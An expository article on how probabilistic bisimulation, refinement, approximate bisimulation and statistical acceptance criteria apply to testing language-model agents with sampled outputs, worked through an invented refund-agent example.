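# Probabilistic refinement and statistical acceptance criteria for agents with sampled outputs

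## Why one run cannot show that a sampled agent is correct

A language-model agent is software that carries out a task by calling a large language model, often several times, and acting on the text it returns. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent by four parts: a prompt, a set of tools, the model with its settings, and the control code that decides what runs next. People use agents to write software, analyse data and answer customers. Most agents sample their outputs. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and the software draws one, so the same request can lead to a different tool call or answer the next time.

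Computer scientists have several notions of correctness for systems with random behavior. Probabilistic bisimulation requires two systems to have matching probabilities at every step, and approximate refinement lets those probabilities differ a little. A probability threshold sets a minimum chance that a run goes well, and statistical model checking uses sampled runs to decide whether the system meets it. All of these are older than language-model agents. The reason agents need them is easier to see by first considering programs that do not sample.

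### Correctness without sampling

A state is everything a system holds at one moment. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) treats a state as an assignment of values to variables, and a behaviour as a sequence of states. A specification permits some behaviours and rules out the rest. An implementation is the system that is built, and it refines the specification when the specification permits everything it does.

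For an ordinary program, refinement is set inclusion. *Refinement of Information Flow Architectures* (2014) writes it as β₂(i) ⊆ β₁(i) for every input i, where β₁(i) and β₂(i) are the sets of outputs that the original component and its replacement may give. For example, any sorting algorithm refines the specification "sort these values" (*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, 2009). In *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, Meyer and Weber (2025) treat programs and specifications as one kind of object and use the subset relation to define both correctness and refinement.

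An implementation's internal workings may differ freely from its specification's. Lamport and Merz describe a server that reports whether each number a user enters is the largest so far, the smallest, both or neither. One version stores every number, and another stores only the minimum and maximum. A refinement mapping computes those two values from the full set, which lets an engineer check step by step that the first version does nothing visible that the second could not do.

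A deterministic program does the same thing every time it runs on input i, so under this definition one run shows whether it is correct on i. If it fails on i, the program is incorrect. Showing that it is correct on every input still takes a proof or a great many tests, but each input needs only one test.

### The agent as a probabilistic transition system

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model with fixed weights as a function from a context to a probability distribution over next tokens, which are words or word fragments. The probability of a whole output is then the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the context and the tokens before it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example from customer support, in which the model assigns raw scores of 2.5, 1.35,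 1.0 and −1.0 to four candidate tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, so the model denies the request in about one draw in fifty.

A hypothetical refund agent calls the model four times in sequence. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked twelve days ago. The first call turns the request into a short record. The second finds the policy rule, which grants a full refund for damaged goods reported within thirty days. The third decides whether to grant the refund. The fourth writes the payment command, which the shop's payment system executes. Each call uses the output of the earlier ones, so if the first call samples a wrong token and writes "2 days" instead of "12 days", the context of the other three changes.

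The state of such an agent includes more than the text the model receives. Hydari and Iqbal include in it the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory and retrieved documents, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world, such as the order database. In each round, the agent samples an output, the control code parses it into a command or a reply, the world responds, and the result updates the state.

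A probabilistic transition system is a suitable model for a sampled agent. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and, for every state s and action a, a distribution P(s, a, ·) over next states. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross et al., 2026) gives essentially this definition under its usual name, the Markov decision process. In work on training and planning, such as *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the agent picks the action and the environment supplies the next state. Judging an agent against a specification requires reversing these roles, so that an action is an input from a user or a tool, such as a message or a search result, and the random part is the agent's response. A command that the agent sends to a tool is a *tool action* and belongs to the agent's output.

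The inputs have no assigned probabilities because nobody knows how likely a customer is to write a given message, and some customers will write whatever gets them money. Fixing the messages and the rule by which the tools reply removes every choice that lacks a probability, so the system becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has one distribution over next states. A run is one complete execution on one task, recorded as a sequence of states, outputs and tool actions. The chain has a single distribution over runs, and each execution draws one run from it.

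### Setting the temperature to zero

Setting the temperature to zero normally switches sampling off. The temperature is the number by which the software divides the token scores before converting them into probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, the top token gets 45.3% at temperature 2 and 86.9% at temperature 0.5. At zero, the software normally takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding. If this made the agent deterministic, one run per input would again be enough.

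Setting the temperature to zero would not make the outputs right. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the model Qwen3-8B at temperature zero on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test set, with increasing limits on answer length. The best score was 93.18%, with 90 problems wrong. Greedy decoding can also make a particular error more frequent. If a decision depends on one token and the wrong token has probability 0.51, a sampling agent errs in about half its runs and a greedy agent errs in all of them.

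Setting the temperature to zero does not always make outputs repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports a test in which one model completed the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They diverged because computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends partly on how many requests the software is processing together. A busy server therefore computes slightly different token scores from a quiet one, and when two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical, but generation was slower.

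Token changes that are rare at each step can still alter a large share of long answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared prompts processed alone with the same prompts in a batch of 32. On one small model, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all at near-ties. Yet in their GSM8K experiments, 53.8% of generated answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Extra training reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. They saw no changes in 32-bit arithmetic, which needs roughly twice the memory and computation.

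Scores can vary as well as wording, although different wording does not always change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports results for greedy decoding across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% in a common 16-bit format and almost none in 32-bit.

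Users of commercial models may not be able to set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can return an error if it sets the temperature. Some providers offer a seed, a number that fixes the random draws and reproduces a run exactly under matched conditions. Reproducing a run helps diagnose a past failure, but it is weak evidence of correctness because it repeats one draw from the distribution, while customers receive others.

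### Refinement when outputs are random

Plain inclusion, which requires that no forbidden output be possible, rarely works for a sampling agent. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software cuts off the improbable ones, every string is a possible output, including a command to pay the kettle's owner $40,000. Almost any agent would therefore fail almost any specification. Plain inclusion still works for a property that control code can enforce. For example, code that blocks payments above the order's price makes the $40,000 payment impossible. No such simple check exists for whether the refund was due.

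The specification must therefore give a set of permitted distributions over outputs for each state and action. The agent refines the specification if its own output distribution is in the permitted set for every state and action. The deterministic definition is the special case in which the permitted outputs must have a total probability of 1.

Suppose the shop changes its prompt, so that there are two versions of the agent. For the cracked kettle, with the record and the policy rule both correct, the "decide" call has these invented probabilities:

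| Output of "decide" | Version A | Version B | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a full refund | 0.970 | 0.950 | yes |
| Pass the case to a person | 0.022 | 0.030 | yes |
| Offer store credit | 0.005 | 0.008 | no |
| Deny | 0.003 | 0.012 | no |

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. When the outputs form a finite list, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

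TV(A, B) = ½ (0.020 + 0.008 + 0.003 + 0.009) = 0.020

The distance between A and B is 0.020, the difference in the probability of "anything other than a full refund", which is 0.030 under A and 0.050 under B. No event differs by more. The failure rates, 0.008 under A and 0.020 under B, differ by 0.012. The distance does not take into account which outputs matter. A third version that moved 0.020 of probability from approval to "pass the case to a person" would be just as far from A but would fail no more often than A.

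One run of this call gives little evidence about whether version A or version B produced the output. A produces an acceptable output with probability 0.992 and B with probability 0.980, so a good output is only about 1.01 times as likely under A. A bad output is 2.5 times as likely under B, but A also produces eight in every thousand. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess from a single output about which version produced it is right 51% of the time (one half plus half the total variation distance). One run can also miss much larger faults. Bhardwaj describes a ticket-routing agent whose accuracy drops from 93% to 71% after a silent model update. On those figures, a test that routes one ticket once would still pass about seven times in ten.

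### Tolerance and confidence

Suppose the shop now requires that the "decide" call fail at most 1% of the time on this request. This limit is a tolerance, which applies to the agent. Version A meets it and version B does not, whether or not anyone tests them. "95% confident" describes the test, and means that the procedure reaches a wrong verdict at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the agent succeeds in 95% of runs, or that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being acceptable.

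The agent's failure rate and the test's error rate are easy to confuse because both are usually small percentages. Suppose the shop makes 100 independent runs of the call and accepts the agent if none fails. Version B, which fails 2% of the time, passes with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13%. Version A, which deserves to pass, does so with probability 0.992¹⁰⁰, about 45%. Doubling the number of runs cuts B's chance of passing to about 2%, but also cuts A's to 20%. More runs change how often the test errs, but B still fails 2% of the time, and only a change to the agent, its inputs or the way it is served would alter that rate. If the shop relaxed its tolerance to 3%, B would become acceptable with no new evidence.

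Nazeri and colleagues also distinguish the probability of a harmful output from its estimate. They define p as the probability that a sampled output is harmful, for a fixed model, prompt and output length. They then use n samples to compute an interval that contains p with at least a chosen confidence. In their example, the ends of the interval jump when a harmful sample appears, but p does not change.

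A statement such as "95% confident that the agent fails at most 1% of the time" contains two numbers that somebody has to choose separately. It leaves open what the agent is compared with (its previous version, a written policy, or some ideal set of distributions), how much deviation is allowed, and whether that allowance applies to each call or to the whole refund. It also leaves open what evidence is enough, given that every run costs money and somebody or something has to judge whether it went well.

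## Exact matching with a reference: probabilistic bisimulation and refinement

The strictest requirement a specification can place on a sampled agent is that its probabilities equal those of a reference, which is the system or set of permitted distributions the agent is compared with. Comparing the two string by string would be too strict, because an agent that writes "Refund approved" where the reference writes "We will refund you in full" would fail even though the customer gets the same money. In 1991, Kim Larsen and Arne Skou proposed a comparison that avoids this problem by sorting states into classes and comparing only the probabilities of moving into each class.

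### Larsen and Skou's definition

An equivalence relation divides states into classes, so that each state belongs to exactly one. In the restatement by van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005), in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, such a relation R is a probabilistic bisimulation if related states have exactly the same probability of moving into any given class. In symbols, whenever R relates s and t,

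P(s, a, C) = P(t, a, C) for every action a and every class C,

where P(s, a, C) is the total probability of all next states in C. Two states are bisimilar if some probabilistic bisimulation relates them.

Van Breugel and colleagues point out that if every state accepts every action, all states are bisimilar, because a single class containing them all satisfies the equation. Letting states refuse actions is one way to distinguish them. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, instead give each state a label for its known properties, and only states with the same label can share a class.

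The example below compares a simplified refund agent with a reference. The probabilities are invented, and the customer's message is fixed. The payment system either pays the refund or rejects the command as malformed.

| State | Label | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| Reference R0 | case open | R1 0.96, R2 0.04 |
| Reference R1 | approved | paid 0.90, rejected 0.10 |
| Reference R2 | passed to a person | none (the run ends) |
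| Agent A0 | case open | A1 0.64, A2 0.32, A3 0.04 |
| Agent A1, "Refund approved" | approved | paid 0.90, rejected 0.10 |
| Agent A2, "We will refund you in full" | approved | paid 0.90, rejected 0.10 |
| Agent A3 | passed to a person | none (the run ends) |

We can check the agent by hand by guessing the classes, here {R0, A0}, {R1, A1, A2}, {R2, A3}, {paid} and {rejected}, and testing the guess. The labels agree within each class. R0 moves into the "approved" class {R1, A1, A2} with probability 0.96, and A0 does so with probability 0.64 + 0.32 = 0.96. Both move into {R2, A3} with probability 0.04. R1, A1 and A2 all reach "paid" with probability 0.90. Every equation holds, so the agent is bisimilar to the reference even though it has two wordings where the reference has one.

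The wording matters if it affects a later call. Suppose the call that writes the payment command reads the earlier text, and gets the command right with probability 0.95 after "Refund approved" but only 0.80 after "We will refund you in full". Now A1, A2 and R1 belong to three different classes. R0 enters R1's class with probability 0.96 and A0 never does, so this agent is not bisimilar to the reference. Yet both pay in 86.4% of runs (0.64 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.80 for the agent, 0.96 × 0.90 for the reference).

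### Which experiments reveal a difference

Larsen and Skou also proved that bisimilar states are exactly those that no experiment of a certain kind can tell apart. The tester faces a black box with buttons, one for each action, and the box may refuse a press. Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, build all the tests they need from three rules:

- There is a test that always passes.
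- The tester may press button a and then run another test on whatever state results. If the box refuses a, the test fails.
- The tester may copy the current state and run one test on each copy. The probability of passing both is the product of the two probabilities.

For systems with finitely many states, they prove that two states are bisimilar exactly when every such test has the same probability of passing on both. *Probabilistic Testing Semantics in Coq* gives a computer-checked proof of their result.

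The third rule lets us distinguish the uneven agent from the reference. Suppose the box has the buttons "decide", "pay" and "receipt", and issues a receipt only after a successful payment. Both systems pass the test "decide, pay, receipt" with probability 0.864. A second test is to press "decide", copy the state, and press "pay" and "receipt" on both copies. The reference passes this test with probability 0.96 × 0.90² = 0.7776, and the uneven agent with probability 0.64 × 0.95² + 0.32 × 0.80² = 0.7824.

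A single run of that test gives almost no evidence about which state is being tested. If two states pass some test with probabilities that differ by d, a tester can run it n times and choose the state whose probability is closer to the observed pass rate. The chance of choosing wrongly is at most e^(−nd²/2), which more runs can make as small as the tester likes, though never zero. Small differences can require many runs. Telling 0.7776 from 0.7824 with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 80,000.

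A language-model agent's state is often easy to copy. The tester saves the text after the "decide" call, sends it to the payment call, restores the order database, and sends the same text again.

Kwiatkowska and Norman argue that probabilistic bisimulation separates processes no observer could tell apart. Their example compares a process that flips a coin and then performs an action with one that performs the action and then flips the coin. The uneven agent is much the same case, since its random choice of wording fixes the probabilities of the next step in advance. A shop that only counts completed refunds would have no reason to care about this difference until it added a retry, as the discussion of replacement below shows.

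### Sampling and underspecification

The policy "refund or replace damaged goods" sets no probabilities and leaves the choice to whoever builds the agent. A trial policy of "refund half of these customers at random and send the rest a replacement" does fix a distribution. An agent that always refunds satisfies the first policy and violates the second, so a formalism that writes both as "50/50" loses the difference between them.

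Larsen and Skou's model allows one distribution for each state and action, so it covers only sampling. In 1994, Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch extended it to let a state have several transitions for the same action, each with its own distribution. The extended model assigns no probabilities to the choice of transition, but once a transition is chosen, the next state is random. *Compositionality of Approximate Bisimulation for Probabilistic Systems* (Gebler and Tini, 2013) states the matching bisimulation, which requires that for every transition of one state, the related state has a transition with the same action that gives every class the same probability.

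Refinement requires matching in only one direction. In a simulation, the specification must match every transition of the implementation but may have further options that the implementation never uses. Two distributions match if some coupling of them puts all its probability on related pairs of states. A coupling is a joint distribution whose marginals are the two distributions.

Segala and Lynch's version, which they call probabilistic simulation, also lets the specification mix its options at random. Suppose a sampled agent refunds 70% of the time and replaces 30% under the open "refund or replace" policy. Neither option alone matches that distribution, because one always refunds and the other always replaces. A 70/30 mixture of the two does match, so the agent passes, as most people would want.

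Simulation, which matches in only one direction, also preserves fewer properties than bisimulation. It preserves what *Flow Faster* calls "safe" formulas, such as "the probability of paying the wrong customer is at most 1%". It may not preserve a statement that the agent can always pass a case to a person, because a legitimate implementation could have dropped that option.

### Specifications as sets of permitted distributions

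In *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, Jonsson and Larsen (1991) label each transition of a specification with a set of allowed probabilities. The simplest such set is an interval.

A specification that requires an agent to refuse some kind of harmful request with probability between 0.95 and 1 has a state "request", a transition to "refused" labelled [0.95, 1], and a transition to "complied" labelled [0, 0.05]. An agent refuses bluntly with probability 0.55, refuses with an explanation with probability 0.30, refuses and suggests a helpline with probability 0.12, and complies with probability 0.03. The three kinds of refusal map to "refused", and their probabilities sum to 0.97. This lies in [0.95, 1], and 0.03 lies in [0, 0.05], so the agent satisfies the specification, but it would not if its total probability of refusing were 0.94.

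A version that refuses 99% of the time also satisfies this specification, but it would fail exact bisimulation with a reference that refuses 97% of the time, even though it is safer. Shrinking the intervals to the single points 0.97 and 0.03 recovers exact bisimulation, so Jonsson and Larsen describe their satisfaction relation as a generalisation of it. They also compare specifications by containment. "Between 0.97 and 1" refines "between 0.95 and 1" because every process that meets the narrower rule also meets the wider one. This is the subset test that defines refinement for ordinary programs, applied to sets of processes instead of sets of outputs.

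The interval applies at every state. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of the time on nine phrasings of a request and 60% of the time on a tenth. Its average over the ten is 95.1%, but it violates the specification because the tenth phrasing leads to a state where the refusal probability is outside the interval. An average would also require a distribution over phrasings, which users do not supply.

Later formalisms allow more general sets. *Abstract Probabilistic Automata* (Delahaye, Katoen and colleagues) combines constraints on the probabilities with "may" and "must" labels on the choices that have no probabilities. A shop could then specify that its agent may offer store credit but must be able to pass a case to a person.

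Contracts add a condition on the inputs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts for language-model agents that pair an assumption with a guarantee, which holds with a stated probability whenever the assumption does. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. If the request comes from an authorised person, the plan must, among other things, include delivering water if needed. The permitted set then consists of all distributions over plans that give enough probability to plans meeting these requirements. If the request is unauthorised, the contract permits any distribution, so something else has to handle such requests.

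### What exact matching buys

Larsen and Skou's other main result is that anything provable about the reference in a suitable logic also holds for a bisimilar agent. A typical formula in their logic is true when the probability of reaching a state with property φ after action a exceeds p, where φ may itself be such a formula. The result extends to temporal logics that describe whole runs. If the reference pays a cracked-kettle claim within two steps with probability at least 0.86, so does the agent whose two wordings behave alike, and it needs no separate analysis. Fatmi and colleagues note that verification tools such as PRISM and Storm use this to save work by merging bisimilar states before checking a model. The saving could be very large for an agent with thousands of ways to phrase an approval.

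Bisimilar components are also interchangeable inside a larger system. Gebler and Tini write this property, called congruence, as: if s₁ ~ t₁, …, sₙ ~ tₙ, then f(s₁, …, sₙ) ~ f(t₁, …, tₙ), where ~ means "is bisimilar to" and f is an operator that combines components, for example by running them in sequence or side by side.

Two systems that give equal results in isolation can give different results once a retry is added. The reference and the uneven agent both paid in 86.4% of runs. If the shop adds code that returns to the approved state after a rejected payment and tries once more, the reference pays with probability 0.96 × (1 − 0.10²) = 95.04%, and the uneven agent pays with probability 0.64 × (1 − 0.05²) + 0.32 × (1 − 0.20²) = 94.56%. The retry helps the uneven agent less because its payments fail more often after one wording, and a second attempt after that wording is also more likely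 to fail. Bisimulation had already distinguished the two systems by this difference in failure rates.

The congruence theorem covers only operators whose behaviour follows from rules in a certain format. Gebler and Tini give a counterexample outside the format. Their operator depends on a component's name instead of its behaviour, so replacing a component with a bisimilar one can produce a system that is not bisimilar to the original. Agent software often has the same problem. Control code that searches the output for the exact words "Refund approved" will stall on "We will refund you in full", and code that checks a model's version string can behave differently after an upgrade that changed none of the model's output probabilities.

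### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding is useful in practice and provably preserves the output distribution of the language model it speeds up. Generating text with a large model is slow because each token needs a full pass through the model. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes a method in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large target model checks all the guesses in one pass. Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for token x and p(x) the target's. The method keeps a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

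The two versions of the refund agent's "decide" call from the previous section can illustrate this if we treat each possible output as one token. Version A is the target and version B is the draft.

| Output | Draft q | Target p | Drafted and kept | Added after rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a full refund | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.950 | 0.020 | 0.970 |
| Pass the case to a person | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.022 |
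| Offer store credit | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Deny | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.003 |

The draft model gives denial too high a probability, so the software keeps only a quarter of its denials. The software rejects a guess with total probability 0.020, and every rejected guess becomes an approval because approval is the only output with a higher probability under the target model than under the draft. The last column therefore matches version A exactly. In general, token x comes out with probability min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which equals p(x). The software keeps a share of guesses equal to one minus the total variation distance between the two models, here 98%. A bad draft model therefore slows generation but does not change the output distribution.

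*Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) independently proves the result for a single token, and *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends it to whole sequences. After any given text, the next token has the same distribution under speculative decoding as under the target model. If a state is the text so far, the two systems are bisimilar, and an operator who switches speculative decoding on should not need to retest an agent.

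The proof assumes that both models use the same vocabulary, that the software can read their full distributions, and that arithmetic is exact. It also assumes that the target computes the same probabilities whether it checks several tokens at once or generates them one by one. The batch effects described in the previous section can break this last assumption. *Lossless but Not Free* (Chordiya, 2026) reports shifts of up to about 0.1 in the token scores when a compressed model on a laptop's graphics processor evaluated the final tokens of a context in a batch of five instead of singly. On a processor using 32-bit arithmetic, greedy decoding with and without a draft produced identical text on all five prompts.

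Chordiya also compared the frequencies of 9,209 tokens sampled with a draft and 9,214 sampled from the target alone, and found no significant difference (p = 0.976). This is decent evidence that the code has no gross bug, but weak evidence of exact equality. The test pools tokens regardless of context, and it would usually have missed a total variation distance of 2 or 3% spread evenly over the 201 frequency bins.

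### Semantic Fusion

The other proof, in *Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026), concerns groups of agents that share a memory. Each agent sees only its own slice of the memory and proposes changes to it. An ontology, a fixed list of the types of thing the memory may contain and the rules they must obey, determines which changes are valid. An agent may sample its proposals, for example from a language model. Zaichyk proves that the behavior of an agent's local memory is probabilistically bisimilar to that of its slice of the global memory. An engineer could then check a safety rule slice by slice, without assembling the whole system.

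The proof requires that every update passes validation, that every relevant update eventually reaches every agent that needs it, and that every agent merges updates exactly once, in the order they were committed. Agents must also sample their proposals independently. An agent's memory may lag behind the global memory, so their steps do not correspond one to one, and the formulas that carry over therefore cannot refer to "the next step".

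These assumptions leave out most of what goes wrong with language models. In a refund system built this way, an agent that records "2 days" instead of "12 days" has made a valid update, and every other agent would receive the wrong number. The theorem covers whether the system's parts match the whole, not whether either does what the shop wanted. Zaichyk says the guarantees concern the consistency of the memory, not the quality of behaviour.

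The accompanying simulation ran 250 search-and-rescue agents through 11,325 updates without a violation. The agents followed simple scripts with random elements, such as a 30% chance of reporting a survivor, and the simulation used no language model. The scripts never produced an invalid update, so Zaichyk injected three by hand, and the validation rejected all three.

### Free text has no agreed reference

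Speculative decoding uses the target model as its reference, and Semantic Fusion uses its own global memory. A refund agent has no comparable reference, because no policy document gives the correct probability of approving a claim for a cracked kettle. The agent's previous version provides a complete distribution, but matching it would only show that the new version makes the same mistakes equally often. A written policy is more promising because it could be translated into a set of permitted distributions, but Bensalem and colleagues list the automatic translation of informal intent and policies into checkable form as an open problem. ShieldAgent, an early attempt they cite, extracts rules from policy documents with 90.1% recall, so it misses about one in ten.

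It is also unclear which outputs should count as the same. Bisimulation needs classes, and classes need a transitive relation, so if x matches y and y matches z, then x must match z. Similarity of meaning is not transitive. A judge could reasonably match "We will refund you in full" with "We will refund you in full once the kettle is back with us", and match that with "Send the kettle back and we will look into a refund". But the first message promises money and the last does not.

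The problem is much smaller for tool actions. A payment command has an amount and a recipient, and a few lines of code can check whether two commands are equal. Exact matching therefore seems more realistic for an agent's tool actions than for its messages to the customer, although someone still has to specify what the probabilities should be.

### Any change in a probability breaks the relation

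Even with a reference and agreed classes, exact matching is probably unsuitable as an acceptance criterion for most agents because it allows no difference in probabilities. If the reference refuses with probability 0.97 and the agent with probability 0.9700001, they are not bisimilar. Gebler and Tini note that "the slightest perturbation" can destroy the relation, and the hardware effects that Chordiya measured are such perturbations. Sampling also cannot establish that two probabilities are equal. If an agent refuses in 970 of 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal probability is about 0.96 to 0.98, and more runs narrow the interval but never reduce it to a single value. Speculative decoding avoids this problem because equality follows from the algorithm and doesn't have to be measured.

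Fatmi and colleagues show that few pairs of states stay bisimilar under small changes in probability, so requiring exact equality only of those pairs leaves little to check. They allow the probabilities in a Markov chain to change by any amount up to some ε, as long as no new transitions appear, and ask which pairs of states remain equivalent throughout. The answer is the same for every ε above zero, so a pair that stays equivalent under all tiny changes also does so under larger ones. Two different states stay equivalent only if they have the same label and every possible successor of one is equivalent, in the same robust sense, to every possible successor of the other.

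The refund agent fails that condition. Its two approval wordings can each lead to "paid" or "rejected", which are not equivalent, so changing one wording's success rate from 0.90 to 0.901 means the wordings are no longer bisimilar. The same is true of any two distinct states that can each lead by chance to non-equivalent outcomes. To hold despite measurement error, a relation has to tolerate some difference in the probabilities, as approximate bisimulation does.

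## Approximate refinement: how far an agent may differ from its reference

Approximate bisimulation keeps the state-by-state comparison of exact bisimulation but lets the probabilities at each step differ by up to a stated amount, ε. If ε is 0.01, an agent that refuses a request with probability 0.96 matches a reference that refuses with probability 0.97. The behavior a given ε permits depends heavily on which kind of distance it limits, and some of these distances are impossible to measure on free text.

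### The same tolerance at every step

Gebler and Tini state the definition for a symmetric relation R between states. For any set of states X, let R(X) be the set of all states related to at least one member of X. R is an ε-bisimulation if, whenever it relates s and t, every transition of s has a counterpart from t with the same action such that

π(X) ≤ π′(R(X)) + ε for every set X,

where π and π′ are the two distributions over next states. As before, only states with the same label can be related.

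The refund agent with two uneven wordings, which failed exact bisimulation, passes this test at ε = 0.10. Its payments succeed with probability 0.95 after the first wording (used in 64% of runs) and 0.80 after the second (32%). Both are within 0.10 of the reference's 0.90, so R can relate both wordings to the reference's approved state. With any smaller ε, R can't relate the second wording to that state. The agent would then reach a state related to the approved state with probability at most 0.64, compared with the reference's 0.96, and this gap of at least 0.32 exceeds ε.

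An ε-bisimulation may not sort states into classes as exact bisimulation does, because it need not be transitive. Suppose the payment call succeeds with probability 0.92 in January's release, 0.91 in February's and 0.90 in March's, and ε is 0.01. January's state matches February's, and February's matches March's, but January's does not match March's because they differ by 0.02. If a shop compares each monthly release only with the one before, the success rate could fall from 0.92 to 0.80 in a year and still pass every comparison. Comparing each release with one fixed reference would avoid this. Gebler and Tini note that the smallest ε at which two states match does behave like a distance, so the total drift is at most the sum of the monthly differences.

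### Adding up differences along a run

An ε-bisimulation limits the difference between two processes at each step separately. Gebler and Tini give the example of one process that repeats an action forever and another that stops with probability ε at each repetition. The distance between them is ε, although the second is certain to stop eventually. An agent with a 1% chance of crashing at each step is therefore within 0.01 of one that never crashes.

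Bisimulation metrics, which Josée Desharnais and colleagues introduced in the late 1990s, instead accumulate differences along a run and weight each by the probability of getting there. Castiglioni, Gebler and Tini (2016), in *Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics*, define the distance between two states through the distances between their next states. When each state has one distribution per action, the rule is

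d(s, t) = λ × (the smallest average of d over pairs of next states),

where the average is over a coupling of the two next-state distributions, and the minimum is over all couplings. If several actions are available, the distance is the largest that any of them gives. States with different labels have distance 1. The discount factor λ is at most 1, and a lower value gives less weight to later differences. If a state has several possible distributions for one action, each must be compared with the closest one on the other side, and the worst of these comparisons counts.

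For the uneven agent and λ = 1, the best coupling pairs both wordings with the reference's approved state. The distance is 0.64 × 0.05 + 0.32 × 0.10 = 0.064, which is less than the 0.10 that approximate bisimulation needs because the worse wording occurs in only a third of runs. The crashing agent's distance is 1, since it is certain to diverge from the reference eventually. With λ = 0.9, that distance falls to about 0.08.

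Discounting seems a poor fit for most agents. A refund agent issues its payment command last, so a discount of 0.9 would reduce the distance from 0.064 to 0.052 even though the whole difference lies in the payment. Without a discount, and for a fixed set of inputs, the metric is the lowest probability, over all step-by-step couplings of the two systems, that their runs ever reach differently labelled states. The discussion of chains of calls covers how quickly that probability grows with the number of calls.

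### Coupling two versions of the "decide" call

A coupling lets us compare two random systems as if they shared their randomness. Hsu (2017), in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, explains that this is legitimate because a statement comparing two output distributions is true or false regardless of how the two systems' draws are correlated. A proof may therefore assume any convenient correlation.

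The following table shows a coupling of versions A and B of the "decide" call. Each row is a joint outcome, with one output from each version.

| Version A | Version B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund | Full refund | 0.950 |
| Pass to a person | Pass to a person | 0.022 |
| Store credit | Store credit | 0.005 |
| Deny | Deny | 0.003 |
| Full refund | Pass to a person | 0.008 |
| Full refund | Store credit | 0.003 |
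| Full refund | Deny | 0.009 |

The rows in which A gives a full refund add up to 0.970, which is A's own probability of a full refund, and the other sums match in the same way. The two versions disagree with total probability 0.020, which equals the total variation distance between them. No coupling can give a lower probability of disagreement, because the total variation distance is at most the probability of disagreement under any coupling. Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2015) restate this general theorem in *Relational reasoning via probabilistic coupling*.

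A worse coupling gives a looser but still valid bound. If A and B sample their outputs independently, they disagree with probability 0.078. If each converts the same random number between 0 and 1 into an output, with the outputs ordered as in the table, they disagree with probability 0.037. Speculative decoding, with B as the draft model and A as the target, achieves the minimum disagreement probability of 0.020.

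Barthe and colleagues use this method on two random walks that start an even distance apart. They couple the walks so that the two step in opposite directions until they meet, then move together. The distance between the walks' distributions after k steps is then at most the probability that they have not yet met. That probability depends only on one walk's coin flips, so it can be bounded by analyzing a single program.

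Some differences between two versions do not matter, and a specification can exclude them. Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs*, present Foxtrot, a logic for proving refinement between programs that sample and run several threads at once. It uses approximate couplings, which have both a tolerance ε and a relation R that says which outputs count as matching. An (ε, R)-coupling of μ₁ and μ₂ exists if

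E[X] under μ₁ ≤ E[Y] under μ₂ + ε

for all functions X and Y with values between 0 and 1 such that X(a) ≤ Y(b) whenever R relates a to b. When X is 1 on some set and 0 elsewhere, and Y is 1 on the related outputs and 0 elsewhere, this becomes Gebler and Tini's inequality.

If R is equality, comparing version B with version A requires ε = 0.020. If R instead matches any two acceptable outputs and any two unacceptable ones, the pair "full refund, pass to a person" no longer counts as a disagreement. The required ε drops to 0.003 + 0.009 = 0.012, which is the difference in failure rates.

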